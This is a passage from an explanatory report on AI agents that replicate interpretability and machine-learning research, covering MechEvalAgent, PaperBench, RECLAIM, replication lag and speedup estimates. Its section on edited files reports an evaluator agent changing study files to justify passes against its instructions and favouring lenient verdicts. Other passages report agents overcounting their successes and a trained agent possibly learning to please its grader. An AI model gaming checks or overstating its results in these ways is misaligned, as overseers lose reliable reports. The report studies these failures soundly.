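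Each evaluation runs three times, and an item passes only if it passes every time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a single run misses a real fault 30% of the time and fails a sound item 10% of the time. If the runs were independent, all three would miss a fault only 0.3³ = 2.7% of the time, but at least one would fail a sound item 1 − 0.9³ = 27% of the time. A majority vote would miss 21.6% of faults and fail 2.8% of sound items. The strict rule therefore suits screening when someone will check the flagged items, but it raises the reported failure rates. Agreement with human judges was a little above 80% under the strict rule and 89.4% under a majority vote.

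### Thirty studies

Bai and colleagues tested MechEvalAgent on 30 studies. In ten, an agent had tried to reproduce a published result, such as the IOI circuit. In another ten, an agent had worked on an open question, such as how a model recognises sarcasm. The other ten were human researchers' repositories, including the one for ROME. Over 90% of the studies failed at least one reproducibility item, and 80% failed at least one coherence item.

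Many of these failures were execution errors, such as missing packages, models that wouldn't load and arrays of the wrong shape, so they don't mean that 90% of the findings were wrong. Agents often fixed their own errors in the next block of code. Repeating code unnecessarily also counted as a failure, and on that item MechEvalAgent and the human judges agreed only 30% to 40% of the time. More seriously, none of the 20 agent-written studies passed the item on reporting uncertainty, while six of the ten human ones did. Over the whole checklist, however, the difference was small, with human repositories passing 78.9% of items and the two groups of agent-written studies about 75%.

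Human judges using the same checklists found 87 issues. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of them, missed 20, and raised 51 that the judges hadn't. One of the missed issues was a figure from a single translation task that the report presented as the average over the whole task. The judges also made mistakes. One criticised an agent for switching to GPT-2 Medium without giving a reason, but the code switched only after another model had failed to load.

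When Bai and colleagues stopped the evaluator from running code, or let it read only the report, its agreement with the judges fell to about 45%. That is partly built into the test, since an agent that can't run code can hardly confirm that the code works. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) provides better evidence, from a project in which agents wrote and reviewed one another's studies. Referees that read only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. An editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the studies' data. This showed which criticisms mattered, which reading alone had not done. Of the 156 major criticisms, 77 overturned the study's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones.

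### A circuit that scored −4.2%

One of the 20 agent-written studies looked for the IOI circuit and concluded that its results strongly supported the hypothesis. The agent had measured its circuit with this formula:

performance retained = 100 × (circuit's average logit difference / whole model's logit difference)

The published circuit kept 87% of the model's performance, while the agent's circuit kept −4.2%, which means it had lost the behaviour it was supposed to explain. If the whole model scores the right name 3.56 higher than the wrong one, as in the original paper, the agent's circuit scores the wrong name about 0.15 higher.

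MechEvalAgent passed the study on following its plan, because the agent had carried out all five steps. It failed the study on the other four consistency items because the conclusion contradicted the result, the effect was missing, the thresholds for choosing heads were arbitrary, and there were no error bars. MechEvalAgent also wrote that the circuit was worse than random. That claim is too strong, because without error bars nobody can tell whether −4.2% differs from the zero that guessing would give. The human judge had also noticed a problem, but wrote only that the result was insufficiently justified.

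The number that revealed this contradiction was already in the agent's notebook, so finding it didn't require rerunning anything. The agent had tested a different and much worse circuit than the published one, so the contradiction isn't evidence against the published circuit. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the published conclusion. A hurried reader who knew the IOI paper might have accepted the report for the same reason.

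Tan describes another IOI-style study in which the agent's "validation" only checked whether a component was on the list it had been given. Rerunning that code would return the same result every time, so someone has to read the code to find the fault.

### Replicating from the paper alone

MechEvalAgent's replicating agent works from the original code. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) set agents the harder task of replicating 20 papers from ICML 2024, a major machine learning conference, with code they wrote themselves. It graded them on 8,316 pass-or-fail requirements drawn up with the papers' authors. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, people with machine learning PhDs scored 41.4% after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts, while OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%. One of the 20 papers was an interpretability study of how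 a training method makes a model less toxic.

Those models are now far behind the best. In August 2026, Falck, Sabri and colleagues used replication to train an agent (*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*). Their task collection, Replica, has 310 tasks, each made by removing one results figure from one of 100 well-known papers. The agent has 60 minutes and a seventh of a high-end graphics card to recreate the figure by running the experiment, scaled down if necessary. Faraday, the agent they trained on 242 of the tasks, is a 27-billion-parameter model that plans the work and leaves the coding to GPT-5.5. On the other 68 tasks, its average score was 6% higher than Claude Opus 4.8's and 8% higher than that of GPT-5.5 alone.

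A month later, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured how much the original code helps in *RECLAIM*. They picked one central result from each of 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, another major conference, and agents had to reproduce the number within a set tolerance. Where the researchers had released code, data and trained weights, the best agent succeeded on 41% of papers. Without the weights this fell to 27%, and without the code to 15%. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, so the strongest agents would probably do better. They cite an earlier effort in which people reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64%) without the original code, though those were different papers.

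### Over 2,000 papers in 19 days

Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026), a public contest that ran from 15 July to 2 August, covered far more papers. Participants had coding agents test the claims of ICML papers and publish logbooks of the results, which an automated judge marked. According to a summary of Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, 1,221 participants tested claims from 2,226 papers. At least one claim was verified in 51% of the papers, and at least one was falsified or contested in 23%. Reviewers overturned some of the falsifications but confirmed others, including one that exposed a flawed theorem about robustness, and some authors began making corrections. Checks this fast reveal failures sooner, even if the papers are no worse than earlier ones.

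For 242 papers, different participants reached conflicting results. Someone replying to a forum post by ProCreations, the provisional runner-up, counted 405 claims that the judge had marked as verified in one logbook and falsified in another. One was a mathematical claim about values up to and including 2/3. ProCreations's agent tested 2/3 and found that the claim failed there. Another participant's agent relied on values between 0.1 and 0.5, where the claim held, and attributed a miss near the boundary to slow convergence. The judge accepted both verdicts because each fitted the evidence in its own logbook, so a "verified" label depends on which cases the agent chose to test.

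Some logbooks contained no real test of the paper's claims. JIghomena, in *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, tried to reproduce a paper about training models against deception probes, which requires access to a model's activations and parameters. The experiment instead gave Claude Haiku 4.5 five maths problems and compared the lengths of its right and wrong answers. The logbook marked three of the paper's five claims as inconclusive and two as toy-scale, a label that Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* required for reduced experiments. It also described one of the toy-scale claims as directionally consistent with the results, although five maths problems cannot show this.

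### What rerunning leaves untested

A rerun repeats any mistake in the original code, such as the threshold error in the Apollo probe. MechEvalAgent's replicating agent receives the original code, so its work is closer to re-execution than to independent replication. Most of the successes in RECLAIM were also reruns, with at least 58 of the 73 using the original researchers' main script. Where no code existed, the four agents succeeded in 13 of 132 attempts.

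Re-execution is still a sensible first step, because there is little point in running a more demanding test if a study's own code doesn't reproduce its numbers. MechEvalAgent also tries to go beyond this by checking generalisability, but its standard is low. Sometimes the agent checked only that the early layers of another model played a broadly similar role, which the human judges found insufficient. Every generalisability failure was in a human repository, partly because such repositories often contain code written for one type of model. The IOI study with the −4.2% circuit must therefore have passed.

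A failed replication by an agent is also hard to interpret. In 76 of RECLAIM's 400 attempts, the agent followed the method faithfully but got a number outside the tolerance. No person had repeated those experiments on the same machines, so Salunkhe and colleagues couldn't tell whether the agent, the hardware, the random seed or the paper caused the mismatch. Many agents also gave up early, with unsuccessful attempts using only 29% of their computing budget on average.

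### When author and checker share a model

If the same language model writes a study and checks it, it may make the same mistake twice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model patches activations at the wrong position in 20% of studies, and that two studies agree when both contain this mistake or neither does. If the checker is a different model that makes the mistake equally often but independently, both are right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, so when they agree, the chance of error is 4/68, or about 6%. If the checker is the same model and repeats the author's mistake 80% of the time, both are right 76% of the time and both wrong 16% of the time. The chance of error when they agree is then 16/92, or about 17%, which is only slightly lower than the 20% chance before the check.

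Maier reports that agents in the 936-agent project shared blind spots because many ran on the same families of models. Bai and colleagues used only Claude Code as the evaluator and suggest combining several models in future. Claude Code agreed with the human judges at least as often on agent-written studies as on human-written ones, so there is no sign that it was too lenient on agents. But this comparison can't reveal mistakes that both Claude Code and the human judges missed.

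Replica has a related problem, because GPT-5.5 both writes Faraday's code and grades the result. That alone doesn't explain Faraday's lead over GPT-5.5, which had the same coder and grader. However, Falck and colleagues had trained Faraday on this grader's scores, so it may have learned to produce what this grader scores highly. They collected 117 rankings from 20 researchers, who agreed that Faraday was better in cases where the grader had scored it higher. The rankings support the grader's scores in those cases, but they don't test the cases where the grader scored another agent higher.

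RECLAIM used Claude Sonnet 5 to audit agents built on other companies' models, so the auditor could not favour its own work. But models trained on similar text may still make some of the same mistakes.

### Edited files and generous verdicts

In early tests, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited a study's source files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to files, monitored changes with version control and tightened the instructions, which almost eliminated the problem. The evaluator still sometimes altered its own copy of the code before running it, or ran only selected functions instead of everything. It also tended to avoid giving negative feedback and used ambiguities in the checklist to award a pass. Requiring a pass in all three runs helps only when this leniency varies from run to run.

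A stronger safeguard is to do the final run without the agent. Starace and colleagues copied each finished PaperBench submission to a fresh machine and ran it there to distinguish real output from numbers the agent had typed in. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) uses the same kind of rerun in a benchmark covering 12 research areas.

RECLAIM's auditor ignored the agents' own conclusions and traced each number back to the run that produced it. The agents claimed 128 successful reproductions, and the auditor confirmed 73. MiniMax-M2.7 overcounted its successes, with 43 claimed and 10 confirmed, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash undercounted, with 19 claimed and 27 confirmed.

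### One judge per study

Each of the 30 studies had one human judge, drawn from three people who co-wrote the MechEvalAgent paper. Nobody measured how often two judges would agree, so it is hard to say whether 80% agreement with the agent is good. The judges gave MechEvalAgent's assessments an average rating above 4.7 out of 5, but no outsider confirmed the 51 additional issues.

A later study offers some reassurance about issues of this kind. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an agent compare 100 papers with their code. It found 609 discrepancies in the 87 papers whose code it could retrieve. Eleven researchers examined 120 of the discrepancies and judged only 1.7% to be incorrect, or 10% if trivial ones are included. That system had an additional verification step, so the result may not carry over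 to MechEvalAgent. The study also doesn't show how many faults the agent missed.

More outside tests may follow. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*, a new official track for reproducibility research, invites papers that use automated replication or critically evaluate it.

### What a check costs

On agent-written studies, the human judges averaged about 1.65 hours and MechEvalAgent usually took under 30 minutes, so the agent was usually at least three times as fast. The saving was similar on repositories written by people, which took the judges 3.35 hours on average and the agent about an hour. Across both kinds of study, the judges averaged 2.2 hours.

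Money is easier to compare across projects, though the checks differ a great deal in what they establish.

| Check | Cost |
|---|---|
| AI review of a study's text, in the 936-agent project | about $0.04 |
| One RECLAIM attempt, including computing | $12.21 |
| One confirmed RECLAIM reproduction | $66 |
| AI grading of one PaperBench submission | about $66 |
| One researcher's ranking of three or six Replica attempts | £150, plus bonuses |
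| Human grading of one PaperBench submission | tens of hours |

Text-only review is the cheapest check, but it couldn't reliably distinguish a corrected draft from a broken one. In RECLAIM, a confirmed reproduction costs more than five times as much as an attempt because most attempts fail. Many interpretability experiments use small models, so their computing costs may be lower, but somebody still has to decide which of the reported problems matter.

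That work grows with the number of studies checked. For *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) ran a language model on 4,452 sets of published code and data. The model flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices. If a person spent 2.2 hours on each article, as the MechEvalAgent judges did on each study, the follow-up would take about 7,600 hours, or more than four years of full-time work.

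## How long replication results take to arrive

An agent can now check a study in under an hour, but only once somebody decides to run the check. The replication lag is the full time from a claim's first publication to the first public re-examination that bears on it. A claim is censored if no such re-examination has been published by the date of counting. A censored claim may be true or false, but counting only known failures groups it with the claims that survived.

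### Fourteen dated cases

Three of the re-examinations in the table below need some detail first. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reproduced the IOI circuit in a larger GPT-2 model. All the components Wang and colleagues had described were active there too, with minor differences, and part of the circuit seemed to do something more general than IOI, copying an item from a list of options. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of the features in a 131,000-feature SAE for Llama 3 8B recurred under different random seeds. The re-test of weight-sparse models, *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, appeared on 9 February 2026.

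Dates refer to the first public version, including preprints and forum posts, so the lags exclude time spent in peer review. The outcome is based on later tests as well as the first.

| Claim | Published | First re-examination | Lag (months) | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation shows what a classifier uses | Dec 2014 | Oct 2018, Adebayo and colleagues | 46 | Narrowed |
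| Attention weights don't explain predictions (Jain and Wallace) | Feb 2019 | Aug 2019, Wiegreffe and Pinter | 6 | Narrowed |
| Causal tracing shows where to edit a fact | Feb 2022 | Jan 2023, Hase and colleagues | 11 | Refuted |
| Induction heads form at a similar stage in models of all sizes | Mar 2022 | Jul 2024, Tigges and colleagues | 28 | Confirmed |
| The heads of the IOI circuit play the roles that Wang and colleagues gave them | Nov 2022 | Oct 2023, *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* | 11 | Confirmed |
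| The IOI circuit keeps 87% of the model's performance | Nov 2022 | Jul 2024, Miller and colleagues | 20 | Narrowed |
| CCS finds what a model knows (Burns and colleagues) | Dec 2022 | Jul 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann | 7 | Reinterpreted |
| Networks combine group elements by multiplying matrices | Feb 2023 | Dec 2023, Stander and colleagues | 10 | Reinterpreted |
| GPT-4 can explain some neurons well | May 2023 | Sep 2023, Huang and colleagues | 4 | Narrowed |
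| SAE features are the concepts the model itself uses | Oct 2023 | Jan 2025, Paulo and Belrose | 15 | Narrowed |
| Subspace patching can produce illusions | Nov 2023 | Jan 2024, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues | 2 | Disputed |
| The Apollo probe detects deception | Feb 2025 | Jul 2025, Parrack and colleagues | 5 | Narrowed |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyme before it starts the line | Mar 2025 | Jan 2026, Maar and colleagues | 10 | Open, since outsiders can test only other models |
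| Weight-sparse models have small, readable circuits | Nov 2025 | Feb 2026, *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* | 3 | Narrowed |

The median lag is 10 months, the mean is 12.7, and the range is 2 to 46. Earlier tests of some claims may be missing here. For example, researchers raised related doubts about guided backpropagation in 2016. Counting those doubts as the first re-examination would shorten the longest lag but leave the median at 10 months.

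Only two of the fourteen claims were confirmed, but the table can't be used to estimate how often claims fail, because it includes only those that somebody chose to re-examine and published a result for. People tend to choose claims that are prominent or look doubtful, and they have less reason to write up a test that finds nothing wrong. The table therefore shows how long verdicts took only for claims that received one, and many never do.

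The median lag is 11 months for claims published up to the end of 2022 and 5 months for those from 2025, but recent claims can appear in the table only if their lags were short. For example, a claim from March 2025 with a lag of 28 months would get its first test in July 2027, so it can't be in the table yet. Some of the drop may still be real, since more people now do this work and have better tools.

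Later work can also revise the first replication result. Farquhar and colleagues published their proof about CCS five months after the first re-examination, and Cooney and colleagues found the threshold error in the Apollo probe 16 months after its release. In June 2026, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues revised the result on SAE seeds again. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), they found that the features that recur across seeds carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. The unstable features matter little individually and mostly respond to rare surface patterns, but as a group they reflect a structure that does recur. Two SAEs may find the same plane in activation space but divide it along different axes, so their features differ. A reader who knew only the work published by January 2025 would have taken the unstable features for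 artefacts of training.

### Where the months go

The lag between a claim and its replication is the time it takes someone to notice the claim and think it worth testing, get access to the model and code, run the replication, and publish the result. A negative result on GPT-2 small shows that the last two steps can take most of the time.

In March 2024, Marks and colleagues published *Sparse Feature Circuits*, which introduced an algorithm that finds circuits of SAE features by using gradients to estimate how much each feature affects the others and the model's output. A researcher who signs as David worked with a team to replicate the algorithm on GPT-2 small and see whether its circuits could fully explain how the model continues ordinary text. They tested five prompts, and the feature with the largest effect on the output matched the model's next token in only two of them, a closing parenthesis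 after "Copyright (C" and "question" after "To be or not to be, that is the". When they traced those two features back through the model, the strongest influences were two features with no clear meaning and one for casual exclamations.

Five prompts are a small test. Marks and colleagues had validated their method on subject-verb agreement, so the result limits how far the method extends but doesn't refute what they reported. Still, anyone planning to use the algorithm on ordinary text would have wanted to know the result early.

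The post has no visible date and describes the project as being from "a while back". It mentions Anthropic's circuits built with cross-layer transcoders, which appeared in March 2025, so the lag was at least 12 months. The same researcher already knew about the algorithm, having discussed it in an earlier post, *Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small's Residual Stream*. The materials were also available, because Marks and colleagues had released their code, data and autoencoders, and GPT-2 small is free to download. That leaves doing the work and writing it up as explanations for the lag, but without dates for the project, outsiders can't tell how long each took.

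*Negative Results on Group SAEs* gives a better estimate of how long results can wait to be written up. Its author and two colleagues spent about three months of one summer on a new type of SAE, found nothing compelling and lost interest. The author wrote up the results when they were almost a year old, after several people had said they wanted to try the same idea. This was new research rather than a replication, but researchers whose replication fails have the same weak incentive to publish. According to IFP's *How Much Should We Spend on Scientific Replication?* (2025), failures in biomedical research can go unreported for years. A student who can't recreate a well-known result often assumes the mistake is their own and moves on, and the next laboratory then repeats the attempt.

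A published result can still be hard to find. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) describe critiques and replications scattered across forum posts, social media threads, chat servers and private messages, some of which may be deleted. Their main example is the dispute about group composition. They propose a shared platform where people can attach replications, negative results and comments to a claim at any time.

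Formal venues for this work are new. BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, opened a track for re-examinations in 2026. In the call for its reproducibility challenge, the organisers write that such studies "often lack an appropriate venue" because their scope is narrow. The organisers also explicitly welcome negative results. The challenge has one deadline a year, at the end of July, which gives people a reason to finish, but a study completed in August has to wait a year or appear somewhere else.

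Outside researchers can get the materials they need for a replication immediately, or never. Gao and colleagues released the weights and pruned circuits from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) along with code for viewing them, and the first outside test followed within three months. Outside researchers still don't have the materials to replicate the work on rhyme planning in Claude, so Jacopin had to use open transcoders between ten and two thousand times smaller than Anthropic's. But open materials don't guarantee a quick test, as the late controls on saliency maps showed.

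Access also doesn't make a test easy to interpret. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* presents language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, a method that Karvonen and colleagues introduced in 2025. Some of these oracles are public, and by the summer of 2026 outsiders had tried them on safety-relevant tasks. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the answers were often too vague to be wrong, and that the oracles made things up when pressed for specifics. Many apparent successes came from paraphrasing text near the activation rather than from any deeper reading of the model's state. But in an earlier version, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, the same team said it was very difficult to judge how well the oracles worked.

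### Raff's 255 papers

The best data on how long the replication work itself takes come from one person, Raff, whose 2019 paper *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* reports the 255 attempts that Salunkhe and colleagues cited. The papers Raff tried to replicate dated from 1984 to 2017, and 162 of the attempts succeeded. An attempt generally counted as a success if new code, written without looking at the original code, confirmed at least 75% of a paper's claims.

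Raff left out papers from 2018 onwards because some papers take longer to reproduce than others, and the newest would have looked worse than they were. This is a form of censoring. Raff was counting successes, so an unfinished attempt looked like a failure. A count of refuted claims has the opposite bias and makes new work look too good, because a claim still stands while the attempt to replicate it is unfinished.

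Two years later, Raff (2021), in *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis*, analyzed the time to a successful reproduction. Survival analysis comes from medicine, where researchers often have to estimate how long patients live while some are still alive. Raff used reference-manager records and code histories to date the start and end of 90 of the 162 successful reproductions. The median time for these 90 was 53.5 days. The mean was higher, at 218.8 days, because a minority took many months or years.

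Raff treated the 93 failures as censored because more effort might have succeeded. Nobody had recorded how long those attempts lasted, so Raff assigned each the average of 218.8 days. Using 53.5 days instead changed the numbers but not the overall pattern. At any given point, an attempt still under way was 4.46 times as likely as the baseline to succeed next if the paper had "excellent" readability, and 0.27 times as likely if it had "low" readability. Part of this difference comes from the grading itself, because Raff had graded readability by how many times a paper needed reading before the method was fully implemented.

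If these figures carry over to interpretability, the replication work accounts for less than two of the ten months in the median lag, so most of the delay would remain even if agents did that work instantly. The comparison is rough because Raff's times cover one person's successful attempts, with other projects in between, and most of the papers weren't about interpretability. But agents could also shorten the rest of the delay by testing claims that no person would have got round to.

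### The SCORE project

Systematic checks have taken much longer to arrive in the social sciences. SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, began in 2019 and published its main results in April 2026. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioral sciences*, tested 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018, so the results came about 7 to 17 years after the papers. Some of those papers had probably been tested in other ways in the meantime, so these lags aren't directly comparable with those in the table.

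Of the 164 papers, 49.3% replicated by the usual criterion, a statistically significant effect in the same pattern as the original. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Twelve other criteria gave success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%, though some applied to only part of the sample. A failure rate therefore depends on how failure is defined and when the results are counted.

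SCORE is much closer to a fair sample than the fourteen interpretability cases, because its organisers drew papers at random from chosen journals. But teams began replicating only 198 of the 1,500 eligible papers, starting with those that were feasible and matched their interests, and completed 164. According to the Center for Open Science, data were available for only 24% of the 600 papers that SCORE checked for data availability.

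The wait also makes the results less informative about current research. The Center for Open Science points out that journals have tightened their rules on sharing data and code since 2018, so newer papers may do better, but SCORE can't show whether they do.

Forecasts might fill some of the gap before replication results arrive. Two groups of people who predicted SCORE's replication outcomes were right 76% and 78% of the time by their best measures. None of the three automated methods was consistently effective. Nobody has shown that experts can predict equally well whether interpretability claims will replicate.

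### Why fast growth hides failures

The following calculation is this reference's own. Suppose the total number of claims in a field doubles every six months. It then quadruples in a year, so only a quarter of claims are more than a year old. If 30% of claims will eventually fail, and each failure takes exactly one year to become public, only failures in that older quarter are public. They make up 0.3 × 0.25 = 7.5% of all claims, although the true failure rate is 30%.

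In general, if output grows at a continuous rate r, the share of claims older than L is exp(−rL). A claim that will fail after a lag of L counts as a visible failure only if it is older than L. Lags vary, so the visible share V is the true share q multiplied by the average of this quantity over all the lags:

V = q × E[exp(−rL)]

A convenient assumption is that lags follow an exponential distribution with mean m. This means that a false claim is as likely to fail publicly next month whether it has stood for one month or for thirty. The average is then

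E[exp(−rL)] = ∫₀^∞ (1/m) exp(−L/m) exp(−rL) dL = 1/(1 + rm)

which gives

V = q/(1 + rm)

The growth rate r is ln 2 divided by the doubling time, so it is 1.386 a year for output that doubles every six months and 0.231 a year for output that doubles every three years. With q = 0.3 and m = 1 year, the visible shares are 0.3/2.386 = 12.6% and 0.3/1.231 = 24.4%. The faster-growing field therefore appears to have about half the failure rate of the slower one, even though both have the same quality and lag.

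| True share that will fail | Output doubles every | Mean lag | Visible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3 years | 1 year | 24.4% |
| 30% | 6 months | 1 year | 12.6% |
| 50% | 6 months | 1 year | 21.0% |
| 30% | 6 months | 3 months | 22.3% |
| 20% | 6 months | 3 months | 14.9% |

In the third row, output speeds up and quality falls so far that half of all claims are wrong, yet the visible share is 21.0%, down from 24.4% in the first row. Anyone who watched only that share would conclude that the research had become slightly more reliable.

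A shorter lag has the opposite effect. In the fast-growing field, cutting the mean lag from a year to three months raises the visible share from 12.6% to 22.3%, with no change in the quality of the claims. Even if quality improves so that only 20% of claims are wrong, the share still rises to 14.9%. A contest like the ICML one should therefore produce a surge in reported failures, regardless of any change in quality.

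With a mean lag of a year, 42% of the eventual failures are visible when output doubles every six months, and 81% when it doubles every three years. These proportions don't depend on q, the true share, but they do depend on the shape of the lag distribution. Applying the formula to the fourteen lags in the table gives 11.0% and 24.0%, compared with 12.6% and 24.4% under the exponential assumption, so the assumption is reasonably accurate. But the table leaves out lags that haven't ended, and adding those would lower both figures.

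The formula also assumes that growth, quality and lags have been steady for a long time. When one of them changes suddenly, the visible share takes a while to settle at its new level. For example, if faster checking also clears a backlog of old claims, failures from several years may appear at once.

### Comparing claims of the same age

The simplest remedy is to count only claims that are at least 12 months old and measure the share that failed within their first 12 months. Growth in the number of claims then makes no difference, because every claim counted has had the same time to fail. The drawback is that this discards any results for younger claims.

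A Kaplan-Meier curve, a standard tool in survival analysis, uses the younger claims for as long as they have been under observation. At each age tᵢ at which a claim fails, it compares the number of failures dᵢ with the number nᵢ of claims that had reached that age without failing. The share expected to survive beyond age t is the product

S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ)

over all failures up to t. Suppose, with invented numbers, that we follow ten claims. One fails at three months, which leaves 9/10. Four others are only five months old today, so they drop out of the calculation at that age, and five claims remain. One of these fails at eight months, which leaves 9/10 × 4/5 = 72%. The estimated failure share at eight months is therefore 28%, whereas simply counting two failures among ten claims gives 20%. A claim that passes a test stays in the calculation, because a later test may still refute it.

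A researcher can compare AI-assisted claims with others by drawing a curve for each group and reading both at the same age. This corrects for the AI-assisted claims being newer, but not for differences in scrutiny. The method assumes that a claim with no verdict has the same prospects as others of its age, and that any failure would be detected while a claim is under observation. In practice, prominent claims get tested first and many claims are never tested.

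Suppose that 30% of the claims in each group are wrong, and that replications eventually cover 90% of one group and 50% of the other, regardless of which claims are wrong. The first curve will level off at 27% failed and the second at 15%. The group with more claims tested will look almost twice as bad in the end, and at every age if its tests come at least as quickly. This could easily happen if agents routinely check AI-assisted studies because those come with tidy code, but not older studies by people.

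Choosing replications for their expected return can make the measured failure rate less representative of research as a whole. IFP calculates that replicating a typical biomedical paper three years after publication returns only 0.16 times as much as spending the same money on new research. For a paper likely to gather 600 citations, with a one-in-three chance of being unreliable, the return is 7.77 times as much. IFP's estimates imply that only 5% to 10% of papers funded by the US National Institutes of Health would be worth replicating. A funder who replicated only those papers would prevent a lot of wasted work, but the resulting failure rate would describe only influential, doubtful papers.

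Estimating the overall rate requires a random sample. Researchers could draw claims at the time of publication, before anyone knows which will become famous, and test them all within a fixed period. SCORE's experience suggests that completing the sample is the hard part, since most of its eligible papers never got a replication. This should be easier in interpretability, where many experiments need only a small open model and a few hours of computing. Claims about closed models would still drop out, including some of the most influential.

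## Speedup estimates made before the replications are in

Testing a fair sample of claims would show how many of the extra findings that AI produces hold up, but estimates of the speedup multiplier appear long before anyone could finish those tests. Researchers base the estimates on surveys, timed experiments, forecasts, counts of code and benchmark scores, none of which require replicating the research.

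### Value and speed in a survey

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has produced several of the best-known speedup estimates. In May 2026 it published a survey of 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. METR distinguished speed gains, meaning how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, from value gains, meaning how much more the work is worth to the respondent, the team or its leadership. If AI lets a researcher build a dashboard in an hour instead of two days, the speed gain is large, but the project may hardly benefit.

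The median speed gain was a factor of 3, while the medians for three differently worded questions about value ranged from 1.4 to 2. One of those questions also covered other dates, and its median answers were 1.3 for March 2025 and 2.5 for March 2027.

METR suspects that even the value figures may be too high. In an earlier experiment, developers had overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. METR's own staff, who knew about that result, reported the lowest value gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. METR could inspect public work from two of them, and it judged both of their claims overstated. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so the respondents may be unusual. The same month, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's staff survey and found that the survey provided little evidence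 about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and framing.

The concern here is whether findings last, and value is closer to that than speed is. But respondents judged the value of their work within weeks of doing it. Someone who found a circuit in February would probably have counted it as valuable in March. The median lag to replication for the fourteen dated interpretability claims was ten months.

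### An experiment that people avoided

A controlled experiment doesn't rely on people's impressions. METR has experienced open-source developers list the tasks they plan to do, then randomly assigns whether they may use AI for each one. In early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. METR began a second experiment with 57 developers in August 2025, and in February 2026 it explained why the second experiment's results were unreliable (METR, 2026).

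For ten developers from the first study, AI now reduced the time per task by 18%, a speedup of about 1.2 times. For the 47 new developers the reduction was 4%. Both confidence intervals included zero. But many developers had declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and lower pay probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks where AI helps most, and METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger.

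Some developers also said the quality of their finished work differed between the two conditions. The experiment measured the hours until a task was finished, so a fast solution with a hidden bug counted the same as a sound one. If AI-assisted work had more such bugs, they would bias the measured speedup upward, whereas the missing tasks biased it downward.

### A forecast for one interpretability programme

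*I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, a forum post by a researcher working on parameter decomposition, gives a forecast for interpretability itself. Parameter decomposition tries to split a network's parameters into simpler parts. The researcher estimated that 6 to 12 months of better tools, with no improvement in the underlying models, could make this work 3 to 5 times as fast as it had been a year earlier.

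The estimate came from how the team spent its time. The team would repeatedly train toy models with many different settings, look at the results and adjust the training method. Agents could run several of these rounds on their own and show people the most interesting results.

Two months later the researcher reduced the forecast to between 1.5 and 2. The team had moved from toy models to real ones, so experiments that had taken less than an hour now took more than three, and the results were harder to judge. More of the work was deciding which experiment to run. The forecast measured how quickly the team could get through rounds of experiments, not whether the findings were true, so it fell by more than half even though no finding had failed to replicate.

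### Code, experiments and benchmark scores

AI companies can count output directly. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company's researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments, but warned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with those measures. A follow-up in November listed lines of code, experiments and a capability index as measures of output.

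Estimating a speedup from the amount of code merged requires assumptions about the code's quality. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), at METR, calculated that this implied researchers were more than twice as productive, if each line was as good as before. Others at METR disagreed with the modelling.

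METR also measures what models can do alone, usually by their time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. Models also designed evaluations for METR staff, who found none of them useful. Interpretability needs both coding and judgement, since an agent has to write working code and decide what a result means.

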